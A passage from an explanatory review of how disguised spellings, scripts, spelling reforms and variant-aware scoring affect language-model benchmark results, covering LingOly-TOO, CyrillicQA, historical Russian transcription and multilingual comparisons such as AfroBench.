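If a model gets four of five parts right in the original, and then 3, 3, 2, 4, 1 and 2 in the disguised versions, it scores 0.8 on the original, 0.5 on average across the disguised versions, and 0.2 on the worst of them. Khouja and colleagues average these scores over the questions in each problem and then over the 82 problems, so a long problem counts no more than a short one.

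The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, but the highest score on the disguised ones was 0.48, by GPT-5. Its worst-case score was 0.29. Models did better when they could reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 0.44 on disguised problems with extended reasoning and 0.30 without it. GPT-5 scored 0.81 on the easiest disguised problems and about 0.31 on the hardest.

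Khouja and colleagues treat the worst-case score as evidence that the models' reasoning is brittle, but chance alone would put this score below the average even if the disguise made no difference. Suppose a model has a 48% chance of getting each part of a six-part question right, whatever the spelling. Its average score is 0.48, but its lowest result over six versions will average about 0.23. GPT-5's worst-case score of 0.29 shows that its answers varied between versions, but not that the spelling caused the variation. Asking the same version six times would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

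Scores fell most on problems about languages with plenty of text online. The average drop across models was 59 points out of 100 on the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 on the Italian one. On a few problems, including those on Navajo and Tadaksahak (a language of Mali), some disguises raised the score.

Removing the examples shows how much models can answer from knowledge or memory alone. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 0.08 in the original spelling and 0.02 with the language disguised. Some of these points came from guessing single digits or yes-or-no answers. On answers that were harder to guess, its score fell from 0.07 to 0.01, so the disguise removed nearly all of its ability to answer without examples.

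Khouja and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from memorisation by testing models on five problems from the 2025 competition before the problems were published online. The models might have known the languages, but they could not have seen the problems.

| Model | Original spelling | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
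| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

All four models did worse on the disguised versions, so memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation. But the average drop was only 6 points on five problems, and there are possible causes besides memorisation and knowledge of the language.

### Whether the drop measures lost knowledge

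Disguised words may also be harder to work with because they look strange. Khouja and colleagues tested this on 172 university graduates who spoke only English. Each person got one of six easy problems, and half got a disguised version. The problems covered obscure languages such as Kabyle and Warlpiri, so the participants had almost no prior knowledge for the disguise to hide. Those who got the disguised version still scored lower, averaging 16.0% compared with 21.7% for the others.

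The effect on humans is uncertain. A one-sided test gave a *p*-value of 0.041, but an analysis that adjusted for the mix of problems gave 0.059. Many participants scored no better than guessing, which would have earned 9.2% on average. The effect also varied by problem, from a loss of 15.7 points in Kabyle to a gain of 4.8 in Warlpiri. People given disguised problems may have spent less time on them, so discouragement could partly explain the effect. Some people may also have used English to help with the original problems, since the Umbrian one includes the Latin words *populum* and *urbs*, which resemble *population* and *urban*.

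Khouja and colleagues report the models' average loss on the same six problems as 8.6 points in their main text and 12.8 in an appendix. Both figures are larger than the human loss. But the reasoning models lost only about as much as people did, so these six problems don't clearly show that those models benefited from knowing the language. This is expected, because the models probably knew little of these languages either.

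Subtracting the human loss from the models' overall drop of about 11 points would leave about 5 points attributable to knowledge and memorisation. This estimate is rough, because different things may be unfamiliar to people and to models, and the human trial used only easy problems. The evidence is much stronger for Japanese, Finnish and Italian, where models lost about ten times as much as people did in the trial.

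Khouja and colleagues also looked for a link between the drop and the amount of training data for each language, using the number of speakers as a stand-in. They found larger drops for languages with more speakers, but only on the harder problems. However, Joshi and colleagues showed that a language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text it has. Finnish has about five million speakers but a large presence online, and its drop was as large as that of Japanese. A count of web text in each language would test the link better.

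Another possible cause is that a tokeniser splits disguised words into unfamiliar pieces. To check this, Khouja and colleagues tested Aya 23, a multilingual model with 35 billion parameters, on the same problems with the text split in three ways. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| How the text was split | Original score | Disguised score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
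| A dash between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| One token per letter | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop, because splitting the words into letters never raised the score. But splitting both versions into letters also makes their tokenisation more alike, and the gap between their scores then shrank by half or more, as one would expect if familiar tokens gave the original spelling part of its advantage. The scores are too close to zero to settle the question, since a model that solves almost nothing cannot score much lower. The unusual splitting also produced about nine times as many unusable answers. Repeating the test with a model that scores 0.5 would be much more informative.

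Choudhary and colleagues provide further evidence that word division matters. Across 629 questions from 64 puzzles, models did worse when words contained more grammatical parts. Marking the boundaries between these parts raised the scores of the better models. Tokenisation may not fully explain the improvement, because finding the boundaries is often part of the puzzle.

### Newer models on ordinary puzzles

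The published LingOly-TOO scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Results for 2026 models come from puzzles in their usual spelling, and some are much higher. In *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.747 on the UK puzzles it attempted, GPT-5.4 scored 0.433 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.397. Human contestants averaged 0.484 on the study's 53 puzzles.

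Those puzzles were already public, so Majmudar and Filatova tested whether the models needed the examples. They deleted one example from each puzzle, if possible one with a word that a question required and no other part of the puzzle contained. For instance, in a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"). The deletions removed a needed word from 46 of the 53 puzzles, but Gemini's average score fell only from 0.730 to 0.662, with unattempted puzzles counted as zero. On 21 puzzles that Gemini itself had judged unsolvable after the deletion, it scored at least as well as it had with all the examples.

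Majmudar and Filatova do not claim that the models remembered the answers. A model might instead work out a missing word from a related form elsewhere in the puzzle. Equal scores are also weak evidence, because most questions do not depend on the deleted example, and a model could have got the affected question wrong both times. Disguising the puzzles as well would help separate memory from inference, because a model that could no longer recall the usual spelling would have to infer the missing word.

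To avoid the problem of published answers, *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before anyone outside the competition had seen them. Members of the competition's jury graded the answers and explanations of five AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points out of 100, enough for a gold medal and fourth place among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

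Knowledge of the languages seems to have contributed little to the puzzle scores. Sánchez and colleagues tested how well nine models recognised words from the five languages. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 52.5%, but Claude did much better on the puzzles. Removing each language's name and background from the problems made no clear difference to any of the seven models tested. The average score fell clearly for only one language, Yélî Dnye of Papua New Guinea, by 5.8 points. Its name contains part of an answer, since *dnye* means "language".

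These results are consistent with LingOly-TOO. All five languages have very little text online, so the models had little prior knowledge to use, whereas the largest score drops in LingOly-TOO were in languages with a great deal of online text. Removing a language's name is also a weaker disguise than respelling its words, because a model can still recognise them. But a gold-medal score on new problems in such obscure languages is hard to explain without strong reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 would probably score well above GPT-5's 0.48 on disguised puzzles too.

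### Translating between invented languages

An invented language rules out prior knowledge completely. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026), models received the grammar and vocabulary of two invented languages and translated sentences from one into the other. A synchronous grammar consists of paired rules, with one half for each language. Petty and colleagues illustrate the idea with English and Japanese, using rules such as these:

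| Rule | English half | Japanese half |
|---|---|---|
| Verb phrase | verb, then object | object, then verb |
| Verb | open | *akemasu* |
| Object | the box | *hako wo* |

The same rules generate both a sentence and its translation, such as "open the box" and *hako wo akemasu*, so a program can check a model's answer by exact match. Exact match would be too strict for ordinary translation, where a sentence usually has many acceptable versions.

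To test the effect of script, Petty and colleagues kept the first language in Latin letters and wrote the second in Latin letters, Latin letters with diacritics, Cyrillic, Hebrew, or Hebrew with vowel marks (pointed Hebrew). Both languages had the same word order. GPT-5, the only model in this experiment, did best with Latin script, somewhat worse with Cyrillic and worse still with unpointed Hebrew. With pointed Hebrew, it translated no sentences correctly, whatever their length or the size of the grammar.

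Exact match requires every word in a sentence to be right. A model that gets 90% of words right, with errors spread at random, will translate about 12% of 20-word sentences correctly (0.9²⁰). A model could therefore score 0% on long sentences and still get many words right. But a model that got half the words right would translate one in eight three-word sentences correctly, so GPT-5 must have got most of the pointed Hebrew words wrong, at least by the scoring program's standard.

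Petty and colleagues suggest that models tend to write sequences of characters like those in their training text, even when the prompt contains the correct word. Some errors fit this explanation. GPT-5 sometimes invented words or put characters from other scripts into a word, such as a Devanagari letter in the middle of a Cyrillic word.

Encoding could also contribute to the pointed Hebrew result. Without Unicode normalisation, the scoring program may have rejected translations that differed from the answer only in the stored order of their marks. Rescoring the translations after normalisation would show whether this matters.

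The experiment tested how GPT-5 writes, but not whether it can understand a text in pointed Hebrew, because the sentences to be translated were always in Latin letters. In the Arabic experiments, GPT-4o lost little accuracy when it only had to read fully diacritised questions.

### English in phonetic and Cyrillic letters

*CyrillicQA* tested GPT-5.2's reading by disguising English, a language the model knows well. It used all 790 questions from TruthfulQA, an English benchmark about common misconceptions, each with two answer options. The model answered the questions written in ordinary spelling, in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which linguists use to record pronunciation, and in Cyrillic letters. The paper converted the instructions too, so "myths" became *mɪθs* in IPA and *митс* in Cyrillic.

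| Writing | Correct answers | Accuracy | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 720 | 91.14% | 4.07 |
| IPA | 715 | 90.51% | 1.19 |
| Cyrillic | 655 | 82.91% | 2.14 |

Guessing inflates these figures because each question has only two options. If GPT-5.2 guessed whenever it could not solve a question, it solved about 82% of the questions without guessing in ordinary English, 81% in IPA and 66% in Cyrillic.

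*CyrillicQA* also reports odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The overall odds were 720/70 = 10.3 in ordinary English and 655/135 = 4.9 in Cyrillic, a ratio of about 2.1. The published ratio is 14.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.35 to 33.52. It is much higher because the statistical model compares the odds for the same question in different scripts, and most questions were easy in both. GPT-5.2 made about twice as many mistakes in Cyrillic as in ordinary English, not 14 times as many. The published ratio between IPA and Cyrillic was 11.45 (5.07 to 25.85). Between ordinary English and IPA it was 1.27 (0.60 to 2.69), so there was no clear difference.

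*CyrillicQA* suggests that the pattern may arise because a model has less access in one script to knowledge it learned in another. The number of tokens does not explain the pattern. IPA needed almost one token per character, nearly twice as many as Cyrillic, but GPT-5.2 did almost as well with IPA as with ordinary English.

A simpler explanation is that the Cyrillic version loses information. IPA records the English sounds separately, while the Cyrillic version merges some of them. The *th* in *myths* becomes т, the usual letter for *t*, so *митс* could also be read as *mitts*. A conversion that kept every distinction would show whether Cyrillic itself contributes to the lower score, but *CyrillicQA* did not test one. GPT-5.2 may also have seen the TruthfulQA questions in training, which could make them easier to recognise in any script.

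GPT-5.2 could read English in Cyrillic letters, which raises a possible problem for disguised puzzles. LingOly-TOO's respellings are harder to decode because they do not follow pronunciation, but they still replace letters consistently, and the puzzle provides translations. A strong model might guess that a disguised language is Italian, work out which letters stand for which, and then use its knowledge of Italian. If newer models can do this, their scores on disguised puzzles will again partly reflect knowledge of the language. Researchers could check by asking the models to name the disguised languages.

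### Solving puzzles and using a language

Disguised puzzles provide evidence of generalisation. They are nearly impossible to solve without the examples, so a model that solves half of them must have worked out rules from a few sentences and applied them to new words.

The models don't always combine those rules into one account of the language. The Olympiad jury noticed that some models explained the same feature differently from one question to the next. In its earlier answers to the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini gave a wrong account of how colour words are formed, but it gave the right one when a later question asked about this directly. Human contestants more often found a single explanation that covered the whole problem.

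Someone who uses a chatbot in Japanese, though, wants the model to use everything it has learned about Japanese, so for that person the 59-point drop on the disguised Japanese problem is not a fault. Disguising a language also hides its similarities to other languages, such as those between Turkish and Crimean Tatar, although using these similarities is itself a form of generalisation. A low score on disguised problems is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer badly in a real language, especially one with plenty of training text.

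A model that scores well on puzzles may still answer poorly in a language with little training text. A puzzle contains a few dozen words, far fewer than the many thousands in a real language. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly between Petty and colleagues' invented languages when the grammars were very small and the sentences short. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, including one for each word, which is closer to what a real language needs. It also did noticeably worse on sentences of more than 20 words.

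Models also have difficulty writing in an unfamiliar language. The ten best entries in the public part of the IOL-AI Challenge, which used small models, did better at translating Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, into English than at any other task. All ten scored zero on translation from English into Komnzo.

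## Case studies of spelling reforms and competing spellings

A spelling reform changes how words are written but not the language itself, like the disguised spellings in LingOly-TOO. Unlike those disguises, a reform usually changes only some words, and people keep using both the old and new spellings for years, so a model's training data normally contains both.

### How a reform divides the written record

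After a spelling reform, a language's older text uses the old spelling and most of its newer text uses the new one, but a benchmark's questions and answer key usually use only one of the two. The mismatch matters most when a model has to write an answer, because it may use the other spelling and lose the point under exact-match scoring.

Before 1996, most German writers spelled the conjunction "that" as *daß*. The reform of that year replaced ß with ss after a short vowel, which produced *dass* and also turned *Fluß* ("river") into *Fluss*. *Straße* ("street") kept its ß because its vowel is long. This rule accounts for over 90% of the words that the reform changed. In *Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues, 2014), researchers used Google's collection of scanned books to measure how often the affected words appeared with ss in each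 year. They fitted the results with a standard model of how innovations spread:

d*ρ*/d*t* = (*a* + *bρ*)(1 − *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the share of these words already in the new spelling, *a* is the strength of outside pressure, such as rules for schools, and *b* is the strength of imitation between writers. For the 1996 reform, the best fit was *a* = 0.229 a year and *b* = 0. If every writer used the old spelling at the start, its share after *t* years is then

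1 − *ρ* = exp(−0.229*t*)

Half of the remaining old spellings disappear about every three years (ln 2 / 0.229), and about a tenth are left after ten years. The reform of 1901, which changed many words from ss to ß, spread almost as fast, at 0.218 a year. Changes that spread by imitation start much more slowly. For example, the change in the English spelling of Russian names from forms such as *Kolmogoroff* to *Kolmogorov* fitted *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.099.

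The new German spelling spread steadily, and schools had to teach it, but many people disliked it. Opponents took the dispute as far as the Federal Constitutional Court, and six years after the reform 77% of Germans did not consider it sensible.

These figures describe books published in each year, but a model learns from text written over many years. If the amount of new German text were the same every year, the fitted curve implies that about 15% of these words in text from 1996 to 2026 would have the old spelling, as would nearly all of them in text from earlier decades. The real share in training text is probably lower, because much online text is recent. The spelling also does not always match the date of a text, since Swiss writers were already using *dass* before the reform.

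### Models that modernise old texts

Publishers can further weaken the link between a text's age and its spelling by reprinting old books in the new spelling. Russia's reform of 1918 abolished four letters and dropped the hard sign ъ from the ends of words, so дѣло ("affair") became дело and миръ ("peace") became мир. Editors have since converted Pushkin and Tolstoy to the new spelling, and most digital collections use these versions. A model's training data may therefore include a lot of nineteenth-century Russian, with very little of it in the original spelling.

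Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, asked 11 models to transcribe 1,030 scanned pages from Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. The models had to copy the original spelling exactly. The table gives error rates in per cent for four of them.

| Model | All characters | Historical letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.36 | 9.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 6.14 | 32.00 |
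| Claude 3.7 | 7.32 | 15.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90 | 16.94 |

Gemini 2.0 made fewer errors overall than Claude 3.7 but got twice as many of the historical letters wrong. These letters make up a small part of each page, so errors in them barely affect the overall score. The models often replaced historical letters with modern ones. The model that did best on the letter ї kept it in only 30% of cases. Some models made the opposite mistake and inserted medieval letters that printers had abandoned before these books appeared.

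Levchenko concludes that the models treat all old Russian as one style, and attributes this to modernised training text and to a design that gives them no information about when a text was written. The evidence for the first cause is stronger. A smaller text-recognition model, trained on 575 corrected pages from the same collection, had an error rate of 1.83%, so authentic examples seem to help a great deal. The models may also misread some letters, since ї and і differ by a single dot.

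Models have also modernised Armenian spelling. Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero (2026), in *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages*, tested GPT-4o and other models from OpenAI and Mistral on Classical Armenian and three other historical languages. The models had to give each word's dictionary form and part of speech. The Armenian task required the classical spelling, but the models sometimes wrote the dictionary form in the reformed spelling that Soviet Armenia introduced in the 1920s. An answer could therefore identify the right word and still be marked wrong.

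Vidal-Gorène and colleagues base this finding on a manual review that they call very limited, and they do not count the errors. GPT-4o's accuracy on Armenian dictionary forms rose from 68% without examples to 80% with 500 labelled words in the prompt. The model may have learned the required spelling from the examples, but it could also have learned the rest of the task from them. Converting the model's answers and the answer key to the same spelling before scoring would show how much of the lost accuracy came from spelling.

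A similar mismatch affected the scoring of a program that corrects scanning errors in old Finnish texts. *An Unsupervised method for OCR Post-Correction and Spelling Normalisation for Finnish* (2020) reports that many words marked wrong were correct in modern spelling. The program had learned to produce modern forms, but the answer key kept the historical ones. Modern forms might be preferable for searching old newspapers, though not for studying the history of Finnish spelling.

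### Languages with more than one spelling in use

No one appears to have published a controlled comparison of models on the same benchmark in a language's old and new spelling after an official reform. Isbarov and colleagues came close by converting Kazakh questions to Latin letters, but this tests a change of alphabet that most Kazakh writers have not yet made. Other studies compare standard with informal spelling, or change several other things along with the spelling.

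Luxembourgish provides the best-controlled comparison. The language has about 400,000 speakers and an official orthography, last updated in 2019, but schools do not teach the orthography systematically and people spell in many ways. *Variation is the Norm* (Lutgen, Plum and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in standard-spelling tests with variants that users of a Luxembourgish spellchecker had typed, choosing common variants more often than rare ones. The study trained small models on standard text, on altered text or on both. The table gives weighted F1 scores for LuxemBERT, a model made for Luxembourgish, on sorting requests by what the user wants.

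| Training text | Tested on standard spelling | Tested on varied spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.97 | 46.48 |
| Varied | 44.88 | 47.67 |
| Both | 68.56 | 65.81 |

The model trained on standard spelling lost 11.5 points when the spelling varied. Training on varied spelling recovered only about one of those points, so the variation seems to make the task harder even for a model trained on it. Training on both versions gave much better results, but it doubled the number of training examples, which may explain some of the gain. In part-of-speech tagging, the score fell from 87.52 to 75.73, and training on both versions raised it to 83.03.

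These losses are weak evidence about the effects of the 2019 reform itself. Lutgen and colleagues changed 78% of the words in the request-sorting test and 66% in the part-of-speech test, far more than a typical reform would. Their models are also smaller and much older in design than current chatbots, which have probably seen more varied spelling.

Belarusian has two competing standards. Most writers use the official one, while a minority prefer Taraškievica, which differs in vocabulary and grammar as well as spelling. *ReMova* (Pilinka, Kliujeŭ and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to translate English into Belarusian, once on ordinary data and once on cleaned data. The cleaning converted common Taraškievica forms to the official standard and removed sentences with many apparent misspellings. It raised the three models' BLEU scores by 2.0, 3.6 and 4.4 points.

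All 854 test sentences had reference translations in the official standard, so some of the gain may only reflect closer agreement with the references' spelling. The cleaning also removed duplicates, text in the wrong language and bad translations, and Pilinka and colleagues did not measure these effects separately. Scores on COMET, which is designed to agree with human judgements of translation quality, also rose by 1.2 to 2.7 points. That suggests the translations improved in other ways, though nobody has checked how well COMET works for Belarusian. Scoring the same models against references in Taraškievica would help show how much of the BLEU gain came from matching the official standard.

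Portugal and Brazil have had different official spellings of Portuguese. *A Neural Approach to Language Variety Translation* (2018) gives the examples of *acto* ("act") and *baptismo* ("baptism") in Portugal, which are *ato* and *batismo* in Brazil. The Portuguese-speaking countries' spelling agreement of 1990 drops consonants that speakers do not pronounce, so people in Portugal who follow it now also write *ato*. But it keeps consonants that speakers do pronounce, so "fact" is still *facto* in Portugal and *fato* in Brazil. An answer that contains *acto* could therefore be using an old spelling, but *facto* could be current.

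*Recognizing the vocabulary of Brazilian popular newspapers with a free-access computational dictionary* (2019) compared two collections of newspaper text, one from before Brazil's spelling reform took effect and one from after. The researchers needed two versions of their dictionary because neither spelling standard fitted both collections. Users can't tell from a label such as "Brazilian Portuguese" which standard a benchmark's answer key follows.

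The same Romanian word can be encoded in two ways that look almost identical. The standard letters ș and ț have a comma below, but many texts use ş and ţ, which have a cedilla and separate code points. Unicode normalisation does not merge them. *CHiPS* (2026), an authorship attribution method for Romanian texts, therefore converts the cedilla letters in a separate step, since a program might otherwise tell two authors apart by how someone encoded their books. *Neurograf v1* describes the same conversion for its training text. A model trained on the converted text would normally write the comma forms, which exact-match scoring would mark wrong if the answer key used cedillas.

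Some developers go further and remove the special letters. The tokeniser for *LLMic* (2025), a Romanian model, ignores capitals and replaces ă and â with a, î with i, ș with s and ț with t, because the special letters had lowered performance in preliminary experiments. The model would write *știință* ("science") as *stiinta*, so its exact-match score would be very low unless the evaluator simplified the answer key in the same way.

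### How scoring turns a valid spelling into an error

A reference translation can contain a spelling that never appears in a model's training text. *Improving Neural Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages with Multilingual Transfer Learning* (2022) describes such a case in Aymara, an Andean language whose writers do not consistently distinguish c from k. The model wrote *ukhamarak* where the reference translation had *ukhamarac*, so BLEU gave it no credit for the word. The training text contained *ukhamarak* 489 times, counting longer words built on it, but never *ukhamarac*.

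How much a spelling difference lowers a score depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a German-language test has a question about the length of the Rhine, and the answer key has "Der Fluss ist 1233 km lang" ("The river is 1233 km long"). One model gives the right length but uses the pre-1996 spelling *Fluß*. Another uses the new spelling but gives the length as 1333 km.

Word error rate is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that would turn the answer into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. Each answer needs one substitution in six words, which gives 1/6, or 16.7%. Character error rate is calculated the same way using characters, and the reference has 26, including spaces. Changing *Fluß* to *Fluss* takes two edits, because one character becomes two, while correcting the number takes one. A variant-aware measure accepts any listed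 spelling of a word, here either *Fluss* or *Fluß*.

| Scoring rule | Old spelling, right length | New spelling, wrong length |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Wrong | Wrong |
| Word error rate | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Character error rate | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Variant-aware word error rate | 0% | 16.7% |

Exact match and word error rate score the two answers as equally bad. Character error rate, which people often recommend as a more lenient measure, gives a better score to the answer that is off by 100 km. Only the variant-aware measure distinguishes a spelling difference from a mistake about the river.

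Some scoring programs would accept *Fluß* for *Fluss* by accident. A program that ignores capitalization may use a Unicode rule called full case folding, which also turns ß into ss. But this rule also merges *Maße* ("measurements") with *Masse* ("mass"), which are different words in both the old and the new spelling. A list of variants for each word avoids this problem but takes more work.

### Variant-aware scoring for Indian languages

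The largest test of such lists comes from speech recognition, where a model turns a recording into text. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) first checked how well people agree. Experienced transcribers corrected a model's output for recordings in 22 Indian languages but left any spelling they considered valid. Their corrected versions still had an average word error rate of 20.4% when compared with the original human transcripts. Some of this came from mistakes and unclear recordings, but much of it came from legitimate differences in spelling.

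Bhogale and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro list alternatives for the words in each transcript. These included different vowel signs, spellings of borrowed words, compounds written as one word or two, and numbers written in words or digits. Sixty-one native speakers added missing variants and removed wrong ones. The scoring program aligns the model's text with the accepted variants in the way that requires the fewest corrections. The researchers call the resulting score the orthographically informed word error rate.

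The new measure greatly changed the comparison between two recognisers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Nvidia's Canary that the researchers had trained on Indian speech. By ordinary word error rate, Gemini was 18.1 points worse on average, but with variants accepted it was only 11.5 points worse. The change was especially large in Tamil:

| | Gemini | Canary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word error rate | 44.4% | 27.0% | 17.4 points |
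| Variant-aware word error rate | 21.5% | 17.2% | 4.3 points |

About three quarters of the Tamil gap therefore came from forms that native speakers accept. Canary was still better, but its advantage was much smaller than in the ordinary scores. Accepting variants lowered error rates by an average of 14.4 points in Tamil and 13.9 in Malayalam, but by only about 5 in Gujarati and Marathi, which have more settled spelling. Ordinary word error rates thus make Tamil recognition look worse relative to Gujarati than it is.

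Using Gemini to suggest the variants could have favoured the spellings it tends to produce, even with human checking. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Microsoft's recogniser showed a similar pattern and played no part in making the lists. For Canary, the new measure was also closer to the error rate that transcribers perceived than an earlier method of normalising spelling was. An average difference of 6.9 points remained, which Bhogale and colleagues attribute to recordings that people could reasonably hear in more than one way.

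These corrections would not be the same size on written benchmarks. A speech recogniser has to choose a spelling because a recording contains none, whereas a written question usually shows the model which standard the test uses. Spelling can still distort exact-match scores on written tests, because two models with the same knowledge will score differently if one was trained on more text in the answer key's spelling.

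The method suits short written answers, because benchmark writers can list the valid spellings of each one. It is less suitable for translations and essays, where a model can choose different words. Whole alternative references help more there. In *From Brazilian Portuguese to European Portuguese* (Sanches, Ribeiro and Coheur, 2024), for example, each of the 500 test sentences has two reference translations. Such references take longer to produce, though. Bhogale and colleagues found that checking a list of variants took 1.2 minutes per recording, half as long as transcribing it again.

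### When the user asked for a particular standard

Accepting every variant can hide a real failure. A scoring program that treated ѣ and е as interchangeable would give full marks for many of the changes that Levchenko counted as errors, but transcriptions with those changes would be useless for studying eighteenth-century spelling. Similarly, a Belarusian newspaper that follows the official standard would have to correct an article written in Taraškievica before printing it, even if the content were accurate.

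Word-by-word lists also accept text that mixes two standards. Pilinka and colleagues warn that models trained on both Belarusian standards may combine them in a single text, which readers of either standard would consider incorrect. If a list allows both *daß* and *dass*, a German answer could switch between them without losing points. Comparing the answer with two complete references, one in each standard, and keeping the better score would penalise the mixture.

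An evaluator can also report a strict score next to the lenient one. In the Rhine example, the answer with *Fluß* has a word error rate of 16.7% under the strict rule and 0% under the lenient one, so all of the error comes from spelling. This comparison is fair only if the prompt specifies a spelling standard, because otherwise the answer doesn't violate any instruction.

Other tests measure a model's choice of standard directly. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a model for European Portuguese, introduces 200 conversations that test whether a model tends to use European or Brazilian Portuguese. For Ukrainian, language professionals and the national commission for language standards wrote 347 multiple-choice questions on official grammar, vocabulary and spelling. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports that the best large model scored 59.6%,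 compared with about 22% for guessing.

That result does not mean the model gets 40% of Ukrainian forms wrong, because each question asks which of four or five rows contains only correct forms. A question can therefore involve up to a dozen separate judgements, and a single mistake can lose the model the whole point. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* instead uses pairs that differ in a single form, so its results can show which rules a model has not learned.

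## Comparisons across many languages: training data, script or grammar

Experiments on a single language can show that changing the script or spelling lowers a score, but not how much of the score gap between English and Amharic comes from the writing system. To explain such gaps, researchers test models in many languages and look for what the high-scoring languages have in common. The main possible explanations are the amount of training text, the script and the grammar.

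Many of these studies fit some version of the equation

score = *a* + *b* × log(text) + *c* × script + *d* × grammar

where *text* is the amount of text in the language, *script* is 1 for Latin and 0 for anything else, and *grammar* is a measure of complexity. A program finds the values of *a* to *d* that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The logarithm reflects an expectation that going from 1 to 10 gigabytes helps about as much as going from 10 to 100. If *b* is large and *c* is close to zero, the amount of text explains the scores better than the script does.

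In a comparison across languages, each language is a single observation, so a study of 12 languages has only 12 data points, even if it collects 60,000 answers. A thousand more questions in Greek would make the Greek score more precise but add no information about the effect of script.

### Scores and the amount of text

Most African languages use Latin script, which makes them useful for studying the effect of training data. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), later updated with newer models, combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks in 64 African languages. Its comparison with English uses seven of the tasks and 14 of the languages. The table gives average scores out of 100.

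| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 |

The four models are within about 5 points of one another in English but 26 points apart in the African languages, so an English score is a poor guide to how a model will do in Zulu. The gap between English and the African languages also depends on the task. GPT-4o lost about 6 points when sorting texts by topic (89.2 against 83.0) but more than 31 in school mathematics (88.8 against 57.3).

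Among the 14 languages, scores rose with the amount of text on the web. Swahili, with 2.4 gigabytes in the collection that Ojo and colleagues used, scored highest, and Wolof, with 5 megabytes, scored lowest. Amharic is the only one of the 14 not written in Latin script, so script cannot explain most of these differences.

The languages also don't seem too hard for models to learn. On tasks with training data, smaller models trained for the task beat the best general models by about 11.5 points on average. In part-of-speech tagging, the trained model scored 89.4 and GPT-4o scored 62.8. Some of that advantage probably came from learning the answer format and the labelling conventions, which a general model has to pick up from the prompt.

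Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had 53 models translate the same 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and then back into English. Three of the smaller models also scored how much of the meaning had survived, which required them to read only English. On a sample of 300 translations, their average scores correlated at 0.78 with the average scores of three professional linguists.

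A language's average score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. The share of web text therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variation in average scores between languages (0.86² = 0.74). The correlation was almost the same among the ten Indo-European languages (0.86) as among the other 19 (0.84), so it does not arise merely because European languages resemble English and also have a lot of text.

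German scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Fijian, Quechua and Guarani scored about 0.3. Maltese scored about 0.74, although it makes up only 0.003% of Common Crawl. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from being an official EU language, which brings translated documents and investment not reflected in a count of web pages.

Translating a text into another language and back can hide a bad translation. A model that leaves an English word untranslated, for instance, will probably return it intact. This seems most likely in the languages where a model is weakest, so the true gap may be wider than the gap in these scores.

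Arčon and colleagues compared training data with other possible explanations for the differences in scores between languages. They took their questions about grammar from the World Atlas of Language Structures, which records 192 features, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. In a sample of 100 well-documented languages, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 0.254 for Maricopa, a Native American language, to 0.702 for Hebrew.

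They divided these languages into three groups by accuracy and trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a language's group from eight properties. The number of Wikipedia articles was the most informative property (0.148 on a scale of relative importance), followed by the class from Joshi and colleagues (0.125) and structural distance from English (0.105). Language family was the least informative (0.019).

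Script was not one of the eight properties, and this test could hardly have detected its effect. The questions were in English and only named the language, so those about Hebrew contained no Hebrew text. GPT-4o could have learned the answers from grammars and articles written in English. The size of the Hebrew Wikipedia may therefore matter mainly because it indicates how much people have written about Hebrew.

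### Whether complex grammar lowers scores

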